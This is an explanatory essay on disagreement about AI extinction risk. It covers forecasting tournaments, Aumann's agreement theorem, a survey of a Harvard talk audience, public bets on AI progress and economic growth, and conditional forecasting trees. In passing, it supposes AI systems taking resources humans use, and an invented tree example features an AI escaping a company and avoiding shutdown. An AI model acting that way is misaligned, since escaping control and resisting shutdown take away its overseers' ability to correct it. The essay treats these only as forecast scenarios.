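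### Slow change or a cleverer species

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and complicated predictions rarely come true. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. This argument resembles Yudkowsky's argument from evolution, but it concerns what happens to the less intelligent species.

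Both sides can accept that most technologies spread slowly and that humans wiped out other animals. A concerned participant can still think that something cleverer than its makers will not behave like most technologies, and a sceptic can still doubt that the comparison with humans applies to software which people design and train. Blake pointed out that humans have never tried to hunt down every last cockroach, so a superior intelligence might ignore an inferior one. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to want the materials and energy they use. Large mammals mostly died out without anyone planning it, which supports Xander, but the survival of cockroaches supports Blake.

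Historical evidence did change one concerned participant's forecast. The participant had used the disappearance of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived as a reference class, and went from 22.9% to 17.5% on finding that the record was less bleak than expected. The evidence mattered because the participant already relied on that comparison. It would probably not have changed the forecast of a sceptic who had never put AI in that class.

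The groups also combined probabilities differently. Sceptics usually listed the steps that would lead to extinction and multiplied their probabilities. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that people on her side listed what had to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose there are four independent safeguards, such as careful testing and effective regulation, each with a 30% chance of failing. The risk of extinction is 0.8% (0.3⁴) if all four have to fail, but 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if any one failure is enough.

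These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree about every safeguard and still disagree as widely as these groups did. The groups could investigate whether the safeguards back each other up, since that is a question about AI and institutions. Doing so would probably be more productive than arguing about whether the world is generally stable.

### Aumann's theorem

One might expect intelligent, honest people to agree if they talk for long enough, and in 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a version of this. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information, and both update by Bayes' rule. Suppose also that their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Then those probabilities must be equal,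 even if the two people have seen different evidence and never shared it.

For example, Hal and Ida know that the balls in a bag are either two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, with equal probability. Each draws balls in private, putting them back each time. Hal draws one red and puts the probability of "mostly red" at 2/3. Ida draws two blues and puts that probability at 1/5. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other's draws imply. Together they have drawn one red and two blues, so both move to 1/3.

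To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between Hal and Ida. M is consistent with several private observations Hal might have made, and each must leave him at the same probability, q₁, or his probability would not be common knowledge. The average of these probabilities is also q₁, so the probability of the event given M is q₁. The same reasoning for Ida gives q₂. Since Hal and Ida have the same prior, they must assign the event the same probability given M, so q₁ = q₂.

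Without a shared prior, this last step fails. If Ida had started with odds of 8 to 1 against "mostly red", she would end up at about 6% after pooling the same three draws, while Hal would be at 33%. Discussing the draws further would not bring their estimates closer.

Rosenberg and colleagues observe that the groups started with different priors and then got little new evidence from discussion and online comments. The participants also disagreed about what evidence meant, whereas Hal and Ida agree about how strongly a red ball favours one bag over the other. If METR found dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but some concerned participants would become less worried, because the finding would show that the tests worked and might prompt governments to act.

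Aumann's theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other person reasons properly, and neither group had much confidence in the other's judgement. Other conditions came closer to holding. Participants could read each other's forecasts on the platform, and the researchers discarded only about 2% of the conditional forecasts as logically inconsistent. So the lasting gap doesn't show that anyone was dishonest or irrational, nor does it show that both priors were equally sensible.

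### What 22 people can show

The institute recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap partly reflects whom it chose. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had given AI-caused extinction a 3% chance, compared with the concerned group's 25%. The sample was also too small to rank most of the cruxes reliably. When the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the same participants, a few questions stayed near the top, but much of the remaining order was noise.

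The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for AI, and most attended three sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent course on the case for scepticism and put in less than half as many hours. The project was therefore a better test of whether arguments for concern persuade sceptics than of whether sceptical arguments persuade the concerned. It also had no control group, so nobody can say how much the forecasts would have moved in those months without the debate.

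A more serious problem is that crux scores depend on people predicting how they would change their minds, and they may be bad at it. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them became less worried when politicians and the public merely started paying attention. When asked about two growing AI disasters, the median concerned participant said after about ten minutes' thought that they would put the risk of catastrophe at 37%. In a second round that allowed about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters. One participant said 90% and another 6%.

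The evidence was also from early 2023. Nobody in the project had seen agents spend days running machine-learning experiments without help, which Kirgis and colleagues observed three years later. Sceptics said they put little weight on theory and wanted demonstrations of what AI could do in the real world. They would have more to discuss today, but they might still disagree, since many of the demonstrations on the list barely affected their forecasts.

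### An hour at Harvard

A much shorter event changed more minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions.

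Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose from ranges of probability for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
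|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This may help explain the institute's result. Most of its participants had already thought about AI risk, so they were more like the people in the last two rows, and less was new to them. But two experts lowering their estimates are too few to establish a trend, and the experts had chosen that label themselves.

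The talk changed people's beliefs but opened a gap between newcomers and experts. Beforehand, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and estimated risk. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher estimates. People also became more confident, newcomers most of all. A talk by a persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

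The way people argue may matter as well. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) studied debates on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. The researchers used language models to help classify the tactics in each reply. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply included a concession or showed empathy, and less likely when it included direct refutation or attacks on credibility. This is a correlation, and people may find it easier to concede points to someone already wavering. Users who post opinions on the forum have also invited others to change their view, which makes them unusually receptive.

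Hostility probably doesn't explain why the institute's participants changed their views so little. Its moderators encouraged them to cooperate and stepped in when exchanges became combative, and 13 of the 22 said they were satisfied with the other group.

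## Bets and scored forecasts

The eight-week debate was about extinction by 2100, so nobody will be able to score its participants for another 74 years. A bet has an earlier deadline, penalizes the loser, and makes both parties write terms a judge can apply. Its odds also reveal a little about what they believe. Someone who risks L to win W breaks even on average if the probability of winning is L/(L + W), so accepting the bet suggests they think their chances are better than that.

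### Six economics exams

In late 2022, ChatGPT got a D on a labour economics exam set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception. Matthew Barnett, who had debated AGI timelines at Epoch AI, offered him a bet. Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won all 24 of his earlier bets.

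By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once. Caplan will grade the answers as he grades his students'. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. If Barnett suspects a flawed exam or unfair grading, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. They call off the bet if Tabarrok has to exclude more than four exams.

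Each man staked $500, which implies a break-even probability of 50%. But Barnett paid his stake in January 2023. If he could have earned 4% a year on it elsewhere, and would get $1,000 for winning, he would have needed about a 63% chance of winning to break even. The $1,000 is an assumption because the terms are loosely worded. Under them, Caplan would owe Barnett $500, which would only return Barnett's stake unless the stake is repaid as well.

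Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the same exam. It scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. It got full marks on two questions about what a particular economist had written, and such questions might be unusually easy for a language model. Replacing those two marks with its average on the other true-or-false questions would still give it 63.5, above the 60 needed for an A.

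In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams independently has a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7 in 64, or 11%. The same AI would take all six, so the results wouldn't be independent and the chance would be somewhat higher. Even so, he must have thought he was very likely to win. After one exam, he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," and put his chances of winning at 10–15%. Almost nobody changed their mind that much during the eight weeks of debate.

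The old exam might have been in GPT-4's training data, so Caplan gave the model one from a new course. GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the top score, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He had not conceded the bet, and the deadline is still more than two years away.

Even a clear loss would be weaker evidence against Caplan's original argument than it seems, because he had started from the record of technologies that disappointed people in use, and the bet is about exams. A reader objected at the time that exam results overlap very little with the skills a job requires. Caplan has changed his mind about exams, and in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) he grants that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will wipe out humanity.

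### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, who disputes that AGI has arrived, made a more ambitious bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, shortened here:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
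2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction.
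8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Tasks 7 to 9 (the book, the screenplay and the discovery) allow little or no human involvement. AI that fails all three can do at most seven tasks, so Brundage needs it to succeed at one or more of them.

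If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus only needs to think the chance is lower than that for the bet to seem favorable to him. The two added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Both also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. The 91% still holds if Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway. Otherwise, the bet costs him $20,000 whether he wins or loses, and the odds are a poorer guide to what he believes. In early 2025, 54 other forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

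Marcus had earlier offered Elon Musk a bet with a shorter list, in which AI would have to do three of five tasks. *Mantic Monday* (2022) describes that bet and questions what would count as reading a novel, because existing models could already discuss *Les Misérables*, a book people have written about at length. The later bet with Brundage specifies new novels and bars the AI from reading reviews. It also drops cooking in a kitchen, because Marcus and Brundage didn't want the result to depend on robotics.

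They then refined some of the wording, adding that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about task 10 and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it, they narrowed the test to 20 papers whose proofs rely on results that are already in computer-checkable libraries or that the AI can trace back to such results with limited extra reading. The AI must get all 20 right. An AI that succeeded on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so this requirement may matter as much as the subject of the task.

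The judges, whom both men must accept, have broad discretion. They are supposed to decide whether a task was feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody tried it. This protects Brundage from losing because no company attempted a task such as writing obituaries, but the judges may have to guess what an untried system could have done.

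The bet has a year left, and some of the evidence is already hard to classify. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the fourth task, but the benchmark's games are simple and turn-based. For the ninth task, if November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, the judges would have to decide whether it counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

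### Five metals

A bet can also change very little even when nobody disputes the result. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted famine and scarcity as the world's population grew, accepted a challenge from the economist Julian Simon, who thought people would find substitutes and new supplies. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of five metals, copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, at 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five real prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

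Simon won clearly, but metal prices depend on much besides scarcity. A recession in the early 1980s reduced demand, and the cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists later reran the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that prices had a 60% chance of falling over ten years if Simon was right about resources and a 40% chance if Ehrlich was. Simon's win would then multiply the odds of his view over Ehrlich's by only 1.5.

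Ehrlich was also worried about damage that metal prices don't measure, such as the loss of species. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because the trends didn't measure human welfare directly, and said he would bet on measures such as life expectancy. Even if they had agreed on how all these trends would change, they could still have disagreed about which ones mattered.

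### Betting on growth and on the end of the world

People who disagree about AI's economic effects can use a closer proxy. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager made in August 2026 between a group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill and another that includes the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The two sides measure the rise from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count. Without that rule, MacAskill's side could win if output fell by 15% and then returned to its old level within a year, a rise of nearly 18%.

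MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so its members should put the chance above 20% and their opponents should put it below. The bet doesn't show how far apart they are, since people at 21% and 19% could accept the same terms. A dollar won may also be worth less to MacAskill's side than a dollar lost, because most people might be rich in a world with such growth. They might therefore want somewhat better than a 20% chance before betting.

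Official statistics also might not capture the event that people have in mind. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* includes an example from Karnofsky, Caplan's opponent, in which AI systems produce huge amounts for their own purposes. Statisticians might leave this production out of world output if the systems didn't belong to any country. The bet runs until 2044, and Caplan is both a bettor and the judge.

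An economic bet can be precise and still fail to separate the two sides. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer proposed a three-year bet in February 2026 with Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. deBoer would win if the American economy stayed basically normal through February 2029. He chose measures such as unemployment and wages to avoid "fuzzy terms like AGI", as quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*. But Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, had already agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that people would probably still do most jobs in early 2029. A normal economy then would be decent evidence against the original scenario, but not much evidence about what will happen in the 2030s.

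Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, so Caplan paid first. He gave $250 to Greg Colburn, who will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Colburn should expect to break even if he thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending by then. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would be far more worried than most people but should still refuse these terms, so few takers would not show that few people are worried.

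### The tournament of 2022

Scored forecasts avoid part of this problem, because forecasters can give any probability and don't need an opponent. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

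The Forecasting Research Institute used scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the tournament also offered prizes for giving good reasons in writing, so that participants would try to improve each other's forecasts as well as their own.

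The medians for AI were still far apart at the end:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The same respondents' tournament forecasts, made without that assumption, had medians of 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI therefore narrows the ratio between the two groups from about nine to six. The comparison is rough because the two questions defined extinction differently.

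The superforecasters and experts did agree that AI deserved more attention. Both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

By 2025 some of the short-run questions had come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

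| AI result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, although neither group was significantly more accurate across all the subjects in the tournament.

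Each row favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four factors would give about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but all four came from the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

This is a weak reason to give the experts' 3% more weight. When the institute compared individual forecasters, it found no clear relation between their accuracy on the short-run questions, which covered the next three years, and their beliefs about long-run risk. The comparison could easily have missed a weak relation, because there were few AI questions and their results were closely linked. Still, the result makes it harder for either side to claim that its forecasters are better. It also means that sceptics can't rely on the superforecasters' general reputation for accuracy, which they earned mostly on short-run questions about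 politics and economics.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree puts several possible cruxes in order, so that the probability of each answer depends on the answers before it.

In this invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI will escape from a company and avoid shutdown for a month by 2030. She puts the chance that AI will run most of a major army's operations by 2040 at 50% if the first event happens and 10% if it doesn't.

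| Escape by 2030 | Army by 2040 | Chance of this path | Extinction risk on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| No | No | 72% | 1% | 0.7% |

Her overall estimate of the risk is about 3.9%. That estimate should rise to 12% if an AI escapes by 2030 and fall to 1.9% if none does. Someone who disagrees with her can fill in the same tree to see whether the two of them differ about the escape, the army or what would follow. The tree also covers combinations of events, which the institute's eight-week project had left out.

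For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The average question resolving in 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, according to the same value-of-information measure the institute had used for cruxes.

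This comparison is fairly easy to win, since the websites' users hadn't chosen their questions to inform anyone about extinction. Eight people is also a very small group. More importantly, the scores depend on forecasters predicting how they would change their minds, and the concerned participants in the eight-week project had been poor at that. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions also has 1,024 paths, and nobody can think carefully about each, so the interviewer has to decide which branches to leave out.

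### Rewarding people for predicting each other

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group. The organisers reward those who come closest, so they don't need to know the outcome. In the 2022 tournament, the institute used this method for every question that ran beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say.

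To see why this might encourage accuracy, imagine two groups guessing the number of beans in a jar without talking to each other. Someone predicting the other group's median has little to go on except the jar, so she should estimate the beans as well as she can. But if she notices that the jar has a false bottom and thinks the others have missed it, her best prediction of their median is a number she knows is wrong.

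Ezra Karger and three colleagues tested the method in 2021. On questions with checkable outcomes, people rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded in the usual way. In a second study, two separate groups of superforecasters made similar estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The first result is better evidence for the method. The method rewards agreement between the groups, so they would also have agreed if both had made the same mistake.

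Someone who in 2022 gave AI a 50% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, and knew the superforecasters well, should have predicted that their median forecast would be around 2%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded that prediction, even though her own forecast was much closer to what happened. The tournament would have recorded her own forecast separately, but anyone who later gave more weight to people with high reciprocal scores would mostly be favouring those who were good at predicting the consensus.

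Tournament participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave much lower forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. The median forecast was 0.38% among all superforecasters, but 0.088% among the fifth with the highest reciprocal scores. Among experts, the median was 3% overall and 0.24% for the top fifth, although that group had only five people. Hadshar notes that these lower figures deserve more weight if people with higher reciprocal scores are also more accurate on long-range questions, but so far there is evidence of a link only with accuracy on short-range questions.

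Another explanation for the superforecasters' high scores is less flattering. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Their advantage came from predicting what other superforecasters would say, and superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.
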